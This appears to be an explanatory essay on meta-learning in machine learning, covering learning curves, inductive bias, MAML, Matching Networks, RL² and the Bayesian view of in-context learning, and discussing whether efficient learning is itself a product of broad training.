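# Learning to Learn: Whether Efficient Learning in AI Systems Is Itself a Product of Training

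## What it means to learn efficiently and to learn how to learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a machine-learning system on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Computer scientists have worked on the idea since the late 1980s. It drew much wider attention after Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained only to continue text, could pick up some tasks from a handful of examples in its input. This was unusual because neural networks, programs whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, ordinarily need a great many examples of each thing they learn. Researchers disagree about what the new ability amounts to, and part of the disagreement is about what "efficient learning" means.

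### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a learner's performance against the number of training examples it has had. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted the repetitions a person needed to memorise increasingly long lists of meaningless syllables. In machine learning, the vertical axis shows performance on cases the learner has never seen, since it could have simply memorised the training examples. Many researchers also use the name for a plot of error against the number of passes through the same data, which add no new examples. Viering and Loog call that plot a training curve.

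Suppose two programs learn to sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and both end up classifying 95% of new photographs correctly. One needs 1,000 labelled photographs to get there and the other needs 10. A test at the end would miss this difference, but a plot of each program's accuracy against the number of examples would show it. Such learning curves sometimes cross, so that one learner is more accurate when examples are scarce and the other when they are plentiful. A single summary number hides the crossing, so some researchers report final accuracy and the number of examples needed to reach it separately.

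A steep curve on one problem may also mean only that the program suits that problem. Viering and Loog give a definition that averages over problems. Write $\bar{R}_n(A)$ for the expected error of a learning algorithm $A$ after $n$ random examples of a problem $P$. If problems themselves come from some distribution $\mathcal{P}$, the problem-average learning curve is

$$\bar{R}^{\text{PA}}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\bar{R}_n(A)\right].$$

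An algorithm is a fast learner over that range of problems if its average error falls quickly as $n$ grows. This is closer to what people mean when they call someone a quick learner. The choice of $\mathcal{P}$ still matters a great deal.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes having a skill from gaining one, and defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency: how well it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill over a range of tasks, allowing for how hard it is to generalise from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. In this definition, skill is only the output of the process, and developers can increase it as much as they like with enough data or built-in knowledge. If the ten-photograph program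 had a mushroom guide built in, its steep curve would be weak evidence of how well it learns.

### Inductive bias

Examples alone never settle what a learner should conclude from them. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) illustrate this in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* with an old example from philosophy, in which someone points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean the rabbit, its ear or its whiskers. People tend to assume that a new word names a whole object, which lets them learn the word from a single example. This assumption is an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that a learner has before it sees the data.

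*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) treats bias as the choice of a hypothesis space, the set of answers a learner can consider. The set has to be large enough to contain a good answer and small enough for the learner to find that answer from a modest number of examples. If it contains no good answer, more data will not help. The ideal set would contain only the right answer, but finding that set would mean solving the original learning problem.

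Engineers can build a bias into a system by hand. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to reinforcement learn* that a system can also acquire its biases through learning, which is called meta-learning. Tenenbaum and McCoy show how large the effect can be. They trained small networks to imitate functions that alternate between two numbers from 0 to 99, such as 5 42 5 42, and scored each network from 0 to 1 on how well its output matched the correct sequences. Networks that started from random weights averaged 0.062 after five batches of 100 example sequences, with one weight update per batch. Networks of the same design that started from weights meta-learned for this family of functions averaged 1.00 after a single batch.

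The two groups differed only in their starting weights, so the useful bias must have come from those weights. That bias was towards alternating pairs, though, so the result may not extend to other kinds of sequence. A person who knows that the sequences alternate needs to see only one.

### Tasks and the two loops

The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) defines a task as a dataset together with an objective, such as a set of labelled images and the aim of labelling new ones correctly. A task distribution is the range of tasks from which training or test tasks are drawn, along with their frequencies. In Baxter's handwriting example, "distinguish A from all other characters" is one task and "distinguish B from all other characters" is another. A step that straightens tilted characters helps with every task of this kind, so a learner that finds it while working on some characters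 has an advantage on new ones. Baxter mentions an experiment in which a measure of distance between images, learned from 400 Japanese characters, was then used to learn 2,600 unseen ones.

He also proves how much a learner can save. For neural networks that share a set of features across $n$ related tasks, the number of examples that suffices for each task grows in proportion to

$$a + \frac{b}{n},$$

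where $a$ reflects the examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ reflects how complex the possible sets of features are. With one task the learner pays for the features and the task together. With many tasks the cost of finding the features spreads out, and the requirement per task falls towards $a$. Multiplying by $n$ gives the total, $an + b$, which keeps growing. Each task becomes cheap because the learner has worked through many of them.

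Modern meta-learning organises this saving into two nested processes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the inner loop works over the examples of one task, while the outer loop works over the set of tasks. In symbols, for tasks numbered $i$:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta_i(\omega)\big), \qquad \theta_i(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{train}}(\theta, \omega).$$

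The right-hand expression is the inner loop, which runs quickly on a single task. It finds the settings $\theta_i$ that give the lowest error $\mathcal{L}_i$ on the training examples of task $i$, with the conditions $\omega$ held fixed. The left-hand expression is the outer loop, which runs slowly across many tasks and adjusts $\omega$ so that the inner loop's results do well on fresh examples from the same tasks. In the alternating-pairs experiment, $\omega$ was the set of starting weights.

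The inner loop can learn without changing any weights. A network can store what it has learned so far in its activations, the temporary values it computes from its current input. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes networks whose inner loop runs entirely in the activations and keeps learning after the researchers freeze the weights. Such an inner loop can work very differently from the outer loop that produced it.

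### How a transformer uses its context

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "5 42 5", a network that has learned to pair 5 with 42 should put all the probability on 42. The text a transformer is given when it makes a prediction is its context.

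The part that matters most here is attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on neural networks and language, explains it in terms of three lists of numbers that the network computes at each position. The query stands for the information useful at that position (what is this verb's object?). The key stands for what the position has to offer (this noun may be an object), and the value is the content that will travel if query and key match. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions:

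$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of each query and key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into proportions. Training, not an engineer, determines which queries match which keys by adjusting the weights that produce them. The weights are fixed after training, but a different context produces different queries, keys and values, and so a different prediction.

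### Learning in context and learning in weights

Consider a prompt made of invented words:

> tovak → red, blont → blue, remik → red, dasit → blue, lunet →

A reader will probably say "blue", because words ending in *t* have been blue and words ending in *k* red. Someone who noticed only that the colours alternate would say "red". The four examples fit both rules, so the choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias. If a language model answers "blue" because of the four examples, it has done in-context learning, which means improving at a task by using examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. The model does not retain the rule in a new prompt that lacks the examples.

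The model could also learn the same rule through in-weights learning. An engineer would collect many word–colour pairs and train the model on them, adjusting its weights after each batch to reduce the error. The model could then answer "lunet →" with no examples before it. Brown and colleagues say this kind of task-specific training usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, whereas 10 to 100 typically fitted into GPT-3's input.

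A model can reach a correct answer through either kind of learning, so Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested for each separately. Their networks saw eight labelled images of handwritten characters, then one more image to label. To measure in-context learning, the researchers used characters absent from training and reassigned two labels in every sequence, so the networks could learn the right label only from the context. Guessing gets half of these right. To measure in-weights learning, they kept the training labels but left the queried character out of the context, so the networks had to rely on their weights. Guessing is right about once in 1,600 tries on this test. The equivalent check for the invented words is to swap the colours in all four examples, after which a model that relies on the context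 should answer "red".

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, define in-context learning much more broadly, as any case in which earlier context improves later predictions in a non-trivial way, including following an instruction or working out what a pronoun refers to. Most experiments study the narrower case of learning from examples, which has its own learning curve. Brown and colleagues asked models of several sizes to remove stray symbols from words and plotted accuracy against the number of examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose with more examples, and more steeply in the larger models.

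They described this as the inner loop of meta-learning, with the long training on text as the outer loop. The description fits even though nobody had divided the text into tasks, because a network predicting text guesses a token, receives the correct one as its next input, and guesses again. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) identifies this as the form that meta-learning requires and describes the result as unsurprising.

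### Whose efficiency is it?

The outer loop complicates the comparison between the learner that needs 1,000 examples and the one that needs 10. Wang and colleagues trained a network for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each on simulated two-armed slot machines, each with its own odds. They then fixed the network's weights and tested it on new machines. In its best runs, it learned to play them better than two standard algorithms for the problem did, again within 100 pulls. The network is a fast learner if we count only the pulls on the new machine, but it had already made two million pulls in training.

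Tenenbaum and McCoy note that humans learn a first language from tens of millions of words, while leading language models train on billions or trillions. But evolution has already shaped a child's brain before that learning begins. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) likens the inner loop to learning within a life and the outer loop to evolution. Hardly anyone would call a child a slow learner because evolution took so long, so a long outer loop isn't enough to show that the learner it produces is inefficient.

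The range of problems the outer loop has covered may matter more than how much training it required. *From Frege to chatGPT* points out that a problem can be new to the inner loop, in that the examples in the prompt do not contain the answer, even though the outer loop has trained the network on a great many problems of the same type. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) contrasts ordinary deep learning, which is general but inefficient, with meta-trained networks, which are efficient within a particular domain. Chollet's definition does not settle how to classify what the outer loop produces, which may well include both built-in assumptions about how to learn and built-in knowledge of the world. He counts the assumptions as part of intelligence itself and says a fair test must control for the knowledge, but he concedes that the line between them is partly subjective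 because knowledge also speeds up learning.

If slow training produced the fast learning, is efficiency a trait of the system or another skill it was taught? Some argue that broad training produces efficient learning, which is just as real even though it comes from training. Others argue that such training produces another acquired skill, which works on tasks like those used in training. Still others expect a general ability to learn that, once acquired, extends to new domains all at once.

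## How systems are trained to learn new tasks quickly

Jürgen Schmidhuber described one of the earliest schemes for learning to learn in his 1987 diploma thesis. It used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by keeping the better ones and altering them. It also applied this process to the breeding methods themselves. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt surveyed the young field in the 1998 book *Learning to Learn*. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell used slow weight updates to train a network that could then learn new quadratic functions much faster than such updates would allow.

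Researchers have since found several other methods, which differ mainly in how much of the inner loop an engineer writes by hand and how much the outer loop learns.

### Learning to compare

A simple way to classify something from few examples is to find the labelled example it most resembles and copy the label. Everything then depends on the measure of resemblance. Pixels are a poor one, since two people's drawings of the same letter may have few pixels in common. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, trained a network to supply a better measure. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two images count as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. For a new image $\hat{x}$ and labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$, the predicted label is

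$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i, \qquad a(\hat{x}, x_i) = \frac{e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\, g(x_i))}}{\sum_j e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\, g(x_j))}}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the networks that produce the embeddings, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The weights $a$ add up to one. If the weights for a new photograph are 0.6 and 0.1 on two labelled cats and 0.3 on a labelled dog, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. This is nearly the same calculation as attention in a transformer, with the new image as the query, the examples as keys and their labels as values.

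Training proceeds in episodes. Each episode picks a few classes, such as cats and dogs, and draws a small labelled set of images from them. The network then labels more images of the same classes, and the outer loop adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. The next episode uses other classes. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a further precaution, randomly reassigning the labels to classes after every update. Label 3 may mean otters before an update and teapots after it, so memorising its meaning is useless and the network has to work from the examples it is given.

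Vinyals and colleagues tested the method on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, using 1,200 of them for training. Given one example each of 20 unseen characters, the network labelled new drawings correctly 93.8% of the time. Comparing raw pixels gave 26.7%, and comparing features from an ordinary classifier, trained on the same characters without episodes, gave 69.5%. The ability carried over a little to a separate collection of handwritten digits, where the network scored 72% and the ordinary classifier 63%.

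The Matching Network did less well on photographs. When the researchers held back 118 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the network picked the right one of five unseen classes 93.2% of the time, against 87.6% for a strong ordinary classifier. They then held back all 118 classes of dog and asked both systems to tell breeds apart. The Matching Network scored 58.8% and the ordinary classifier 59.8%. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that this was because the training episodes had mixed classes at random, so the network had rarely had to separate similar ones. They did not test this explanation, but the result shows that practice at learning new classes from one example may not help when the new classes differ from one another in an unfamiliar way.

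### Learning where to start

Matching Networks only classify, but model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) applies to any system that learns by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures error, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Networks normally need a great many such steps. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) looked for starting weights from which one or a few steps would greatly improve performance on a new task.

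Call the starting weights $\theta$. The inner loop takes a step of size $\alpha$ on task $i$, which gives the adapted weights $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$. The outer loop measures the loss after that step, on fresh examples from the same task, and moves the starting weights to reduce it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big),$$

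where $\beta$ is the size of the outer step.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and there are two tasks, each with loss $(\theta - c)^2/2$, where the best value $c$ is 0 for the first task and 4 for the second. At $\theta = 2$, both losses are 2, and the gradients, $\theta - c$, are 2 and −2. One inner step with $\alpha = 0.5$ therefore takes $\theta$ to 1 on the first task and to 3 on the second, which reduces each loss to 0.5. The outer gradient is the sum of $(1-\alpha)^2(\theta - c)$ over the two tasks, or $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the starting point does not change. If training had begun at $\theta = 0$, the outer gradient would have been −1, and the update would have moved $\theta$ up towards 2.

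Ordinary training on both tasks at once would also have settled on 2, so the example does not show what MAML adds. If the second loss is instead twice as steep, $(\theta - 4)^2$, one inner step of the same size lands exactly on 4 from any starting point. The best starting point for MAML is therefore 0, where the first task needs no adaptation and the second needs one step. Ordinary training minimises the total loss before any adaptation and settles at $8/3$, where one step still leaves a loss of 0.89 on the first task. The MAML starting point has a higher total loss before adaptation but a lower one after it.

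Finn and colleagues found the same with sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and offset, and the network had to predict the whole wave from a few points on it. When a network was trained on all the waves together, its training data contained contradictory answers for the same input, and it still could not fit a wave after fine-tuning (further training) on five points. Five points were enough when the network started from MAML's weights. It could even fill in half of the range when all the points lay in the other half, so the starting weights must have captured something about the shape of sine waves.

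Each system received one labelled example of each of five unseen classes from miniImageNet, a set of small photographs. MAML then labelled 48.7% of new photographs correctly, compared with 43.6% for Matching Networks, 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 20% for guessing. MAML's outer update contains a gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. A version that leaves out these second derivatives scored 48.1% and ran about a third faster. In the one-weight example, leaving them out doubles the outer gradient without changing its direction.

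The method also worked for simulated robots that had to run in a given direction or at a given speed. They did well after two or three training steps from MAML's starting weights, with 20 or 40 trial runs per step. Ordinary pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

### Learning the update rule

In MAML, engineers still supply the learning rule itself, gradient descent. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced it with a rule that a second network learns. In a general form, each step on a task is

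$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_\varphi\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\big).$$

Gradient descent is the special case in which $g$ multiplies the gradient by $-\alpha$. Andrychowicz and colleagues made $g$ a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. An LSTM reads its input one step at a time and can hold information over many steps, so it can take earlier gradients into account. The outer loop adjusts $g$'s weights $\varphi$ so that the losses of the models $g$ trains fall quickly.

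These learned rules beat standard hand-designed ones on the kinds of task they were trained for, including training small neural networks and redrawing photographs in the style of a painting. They also worked on new tasks with similar structure. But learning more of the update procedure did not always produce a better learner. In 2017 Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle trained a system that learned both its starting weights and its update rule. In Finn and colleagues' comparison, it scored 43.4% on miniImageNet, about five points below MAML, which uses plain gradient steps. A learned rule for reinforcement learning was published in 2025.

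### Learning in the activations

The recurrent network in Wang and colleagues' slot-machine experiment learned through changes in its activations while its weights stayed fixed. Yan Duan and colleagues proposed the same approach that month in *RL²* (2016). Both groups used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. With mazes as the tasks, the procedure works as follows.

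1. Draw a new maze and clear the network's memory.
2. At each step, give the network its current view, its last action and the reward that followed. It updates its memory and chooses a move.
3. Let it attempt the same maze several times without clearing the memory.
4. Adjust the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts, then draw another maze.

When an agent trains across many mazes, its weights come to encode a way of exploring and of remembering what it found, because this helps in every maze, whereas the layout of one maze would be of no use in the next. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with an agent that trains in a single maze and learns only its solution.

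*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a network of this kind whose outer loop was model-free, meaning it strengthened rewarded actions without predicting where they would lead. On a standard laboratory task, the trained network still behaved like a model-based learner, which takes into account where each action leads. It also learned faster or more slowly depending on how changeable its surroundings were, and neither behaviour had been programmed in.

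*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that such networks performed nearly as well as the best known algorithms on simple reinforcement-learning tasks, but that complex tasks remained an open problem. The networks also had to learn things that are built into other methods. Finn and colleagues compared MAML with an earlier memory-based system on Omniglot, using similarly simple networks for both. With one example of each of five characters, MAML scored 89.7% and the memory-based system scored 82.8%.

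| Method | What engineers specify | What training supplies | What changes on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (Matching Networks) | A weighted vote over labelled examples | The embeddings | The stored examples |
| Learned starting point (MAML) | Gradient descent | The starting weights | The weights |
| Learned update rule | A network that turns gradients into weight changes | The rule | The weights |
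| Learning in activations (RL²) | A network with memory, and feedback as input | The whole learning procedure | The activations |

The hand-written part, gradient descent, matters most when a task is unlike anything in training. Gradient descent will usually keep reducing the error on such a task if it has enough examples, even from a bad starting point. A procedure learned entirely through training may not keep improving in the same way.

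### Why the result approximates Bayesian prediction

Some networks learn new tasks in their activations. Ortega and colleagues show mathematically that when the outer loop trains such a network to predict sequences from a range of tasks, the Bayesian predictor for that range has the lowest possible error. A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability for each possible task and raises or lowers it according to how well that task explains the observations so far. It then averages the forecasts it would make for each task, weighted by the current probabilities.

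Training first draws a hidden task $k$ with probability $P(k)$. The task then generates a sequence $x = x_1 x_2 \dots x_T$ with probability $P(x \mid k)$. The network never sees $k$. At each step it gives every possible next symbol a probability $\pi$, and its loss is $-\log \pi$ of the symbol that actually comes, which is small for a confident correct forecast and large for a confident wrong one. Over a whole sequence the losses add up to $-\log \pi(x)$. The average over all tasks and sequences is

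$$\sum_k P(k) \sum_x P(x \mid k)\,\big[-\log \pi(x)\big] = -\sum_x P(x) \log \pi(x), \qquad P(x) = \sum_k P(k)\,P(x \mid k).$$

The individual tasks have dropped out, because the network's forecast cannot depend on something it never sees. Only the mixture $P(x)$ remains. The right-hand side splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x P(x) \log \pi(x) = -\sum_x P(x) \log P(x) + \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

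Nothing the network does affects the first part. The second part measures how far $\pi$ is from $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when $\pi = P$, and the forecast for the next symbol is then

$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_k P(k \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid k, x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything observed so far. This is the Bayesian predictor.

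Of all the training sequences that begin the same way as the current one, some fraction continue with a particular symbol. A network has the lowest average loss if it predicts that symbol with a probability equal to this fraction, which is also the probability given by Bayes' rule. The network never has to apply the rule explicitly, and nobody has to tell it how common each task is.

The ideal network's total loss on a task $k$ is at most $\log 1/P(k)$ higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start, because $P(x)$ is at least $P(k)P(x \mid k)$. For a task that makes up one in a thousand of the training tasks, this limit is about 10 bits, however long the sequence. The limit is higher for rarer tasks, and there is no limit for a task with probability zero in training.

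### Two learners and a coin

Suppose one learner has trained only on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, with both kinds equally common. Another has trained on coins whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Each predicts optimally for the coins it trained on. Each is then tested on a coin that always lands heads.

The first learner starts by forecasting heads with probability 0.5. A head is four times as probable with the 0.8 coin as with the 0.2 coin, so after one head the learner gives the 0.8 coin a probability of 4/5. Its next forecast is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Each further head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.8 coin by four. After ten heads the odds are more than a million to one, and the learner is almost certain that it has the 0.8 coin. But its forecast is a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.8, so it can't exceed 0.8.

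For the second learner, Bayes' rule reduces to a formula in the numbers of heads and tosses so far:

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{\text{heads} + 1}{\text{tosses} + 2}.$$

After ten heads in ten tosses this gives 11/12, or about 0.917, and it keeps rising towards 1.

| Heads in a row | Trained on 0.2 and 0.8 | Trained on all biases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.750 |
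| 3 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.799999 | 0.917 |
| 100 | just under 0.8 | 0.990 |

Narrow training made the first learner quicker on the two coins it was trained for. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the first ten tosses give eight heads and two tails, the first learner forecasts almost exactly 0.8 while the second is still at 0.75. The same training also left the first learner unable to learn any other coin. Broader training removes this limit but makes learning those two coins somewhat slower.

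Both sides of the dispute about learned efficiency can use this example. The first learner can use its tosses only to learn which of two familiar coins it has. The second can learn the bias of a coin it has not seen before, because its training covered the whole range of biases. But it has only learned to estimate biases, so if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, it would keep forecasting about 0.5.

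### Whether real networks behave this way

The derivation describes the lowest possible loss, and a real network may not reach it. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses, with coins of all biases. They plotted the network's memory states, which formed nearly the same grid as a table that counts heads and tails. Heads followed by tails led to almost the same memory state as tails followed by heads, which is correct because the order of the tosses carries no information about the bias.

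Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks on 14 sets of tasks simple enough to have an exact Bayesian solution, with ten networks for each set. Ten of the sets were prediction problems and four were two-armed slot machines. The networks' predictions were practically indistinguishable from those of the exact solution, and their rewards on the slot machines were almost the same. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but later converged on the same behaviour.

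The researchers also examined how the networks produced their outputs. They fitted a mapping from each network's memory states to the states of the exact Bayesian program, and found that the program gave the same output as the network when started from the mapped state. Mapping in the other direction sometimes failed, probably because the networks stored details that the program discards, such as the order of the tosses.

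When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the network's memory with a short window on the most recent steps, performance dropped sharply, and on some tasks a longer window did not fully restore it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states two general conditions for learning the Bayesian solution: the network must be expressive enough to represent it, and training must find it. Both conditions plausibly hold for coin and slot-machine tasks. For harder tasks, nobody can compute the exact solution, so there is no way to check how close a network has come to it.

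The result also doesn't cover histories that training almost never produces. About one in twenty of the first learner's ten-toss training sequences would be all heads, so a real network would often be trained to forecast 0.8 there. A run of 100 heads would turn up about once in ten billion sequences. After such a run, the forecast depends on how the network extrapolates, and it need not be Bayesian. Ortega and colleagues list generalisation beyond the training distribution among the open problems.

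### Which methods are in use now

Most of these results are nearly a decade old, and some of the methods have since fared better than others. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) reports that meta-learning is used in robotics, where a machine may have only a few demonstrations to learn from, and in medicine, where data on a single patient or a rare disease is scarce. Engineers also use it in control systems whose properties drift over time, and to prepare models for space missions that have to adapt to changing conditions.

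The largest systems learn in their activations, as RL² did, but use transformers instead of recurrent networks. Language models since GPT-3 work this way, as does TabPFN, a transformer that reads a new table of data as input and then makes predictions for it. Louis Kirsch and colleagues used the same principle to train transformers as general-purpose learners. Hoppmann and Scholz trace AdA, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, directly back to RL².

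Ortega and colleagues show how meta-learning can arise even when, as with language models, nobody has divided the training data into tasks. A predictor with a finite memory that reads an endless stream of data must repeatedly return to some memory state. Each stretch between two returns starts from the same state but at a different point in the stream, so it is like a new task for the predictor. They caution that engineers cannot easily control what the system learns to learn.

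Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show behaviour that once required specially designed training, and that it is hard to tell how much of it is genuine meta-learning. In the coin example, a researcher can write down the training distribution and work out which coins a learner cannot learn, but no one can do this for internet text.

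## The case that efficient learning is a product of broad training

The coin learner that had trained on every bias could learn any new coin. Some researchers expect this to hold well beyond coins. They think a network trained on enough varied tasks will become an efficient learner, because learning how to learn takes fewer resources than storing an answer for every task. Jeff Clune, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern hold versions of this view, though they differ on how much of the process people still need to design.

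### Why learning can be cheaper than memorising

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3, gives the most explicit account of why broad training should produce efficient learning. It starts with the example of a network that memorises sums. Gwern guesses that tens of thousands of sums fit into the space that a general method of addition would need. But there are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000 and a trillion ways to pair two below a million, while the method stays about the same size. Internet text contains too many sums for a network to memorise them all, so a network that has the method will eventually predict the text better.

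The same reasoning applies to learning itself. With numbers from 0 to 99 there are 9,900 alternating sequences like 5 42 5 42, and a network could store each one as a separate fact. It could also learn to copy the number two places back, which works for all of them, including pairs it never saw in training. If storing one task takes up $s$ units of a network's capacity and a general learning procedure takes up $c$, the procedure is the cheaper solution once the number of tasks $N$ satisfies

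$$N > \frac{c}{s}.$$

Gwern claims that internet text contains so many small tasks, each slightly different from the last, that $N$ is far beyond this point. Parts of the network that only memorise then "either fail to predict well or bloat unacceptably".

This argument is about which solution is simpler, but training also has to reach that solution. Gwern calls neural networks "lazy" because they learn memorised answers and superficial patterns most quickly. If the data is too easy or too narrow, they may learn nothing more. Gwern suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller models, in which the mistakes of the memorising models cancel out and simpler solutions dominate. Gwern presents this as a guess about a question that researchers still debate.

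A larger network can also memorise more, which should make learning less necessary. Gwern answers that GPT-2, 117 times smaller than GPT-3, may have been too small to implement a general learning procedure, or may not have been trained long enough to acquire one.

Video games provide more direct evidence about the effect of broad training. In CoinRun and Procgen, a computer generates the levels, so researchers can choose how many an agent trains on. Gwern reports that agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to do well on levels they had never seen. This shows that variety can replace memorising with a more general skill, but it doesn't show how far that skill extends, because the new levels came from the same generators.

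The essay also quotes Matthew Botvinick, who worked on the slot-machine experiments of Wang and colleagues. He described meta-learning as "something that just happens" when a system with memory trains by reinforcement learning on a series of interrelated tasks. The tasks must be interrelated because a learner can't carry anything over between tasks that have nothing in common.

Gwern did not find this kind of argument convincing before GPT-3. A model that predicted text perfectly would have to be intelligent, but training one might have required more text than exists, or the model might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason. As far as Gwern knew, nobody had predicted how large a model would need to be for the new abilities to appear. The theory therefore depends heavily on what large models turned out to do.

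### How much people still need to design

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) draws a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they trained whole systems on data, which worked better and suited more kinds of task. Clune expects learned learning algorithms to replace hand-designed ones in the same way. He proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and the tasks it trains on.

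Clune also appeals to evolution, a simple process with no understanding of learning that still produced animals that learn quickly. He takes this as proof that the approach can work, but concedes that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation". The example proves that some outer loop can produce efficient, general learners, but not whether one can do so with a practical amount of computation.

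Clune thinks the choice of tasks matters a great deal. Programs have mastered Go by playing against themselves, so their opponent improves as they do. But he argues that no amount of this practice would teach them to drive or write poetry, because the game never changes. He wants algorithms that invent new environments as the learner improves, and he and his colleagues built an early one called POET. GPT-3 was developed without such an algorithm. People chose its architecture and training text, and only the way it learns from examples in its input came from training. Its success therefore fits Gwern's version of the view better than Clune's.

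Schmidhuber's programme is the oldest of the three. In 2010 he and Tom Schaul defined a meta-learning algorithm as one that uses experience to change a learning method so that the method learns better from further experience. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* adopts this definition, under which a system that only becomes more skilled has not meta-learned. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, which Clune cites as an early attempt to generate tasks automatically, keeps searching for problems that the system cannot yet solve.

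Schmidhuber and his colleagues have designed algorithms that are optimal in theory for extremely wide ranges of problems. Gwern objects that some of these would need computers bigger than the universe. The algorithms suggest that a general learner is possible in theory, but the practical question is whether ordinary training can produce a usable one.

### Monkeys that learned to learn

The classic experiment on learning to learn dates from 1949, when the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys 344 problems in which they had to choose between two objects, one of which hid food. According to Medin (1972), this was the first experiment designed to study how monkeys transfer learning from one problem to another. Each problem used a new pair of objects, and the food stayed with the same object throughout. A monkey could only guess on the first trial, which served only to show it which object hid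 the food.

On the early problems, the monkeys improved gradually over many trials. By the end of the experiment, they usually chose correctly from the second trial of each problem onwards. Harlow called this acquired ability a learning set, and Thomas (2019), in *Learning to learn*, credits Harlow's article with the first clear description of the idea.

One rule solves any problem of Harlow's type after one trial: choose the same object again if it had food under it, and switch if it didn't. Remembering which of the earlier objects had food under them would not have helped with a new pair. The experiment is therefore a good example of varied practice leading to very fast learning.

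Harlow's experiment also illustrates how narrow such learning can be. If the food had moved to the other object after every trial, a monkey that followed the rule would have chosen wrongly on every trial after the first. The monkeys had become efficient at problems in which the food stays put, but the experiment does not show whether they had become better learners in general.

### Larger models gained more from examples

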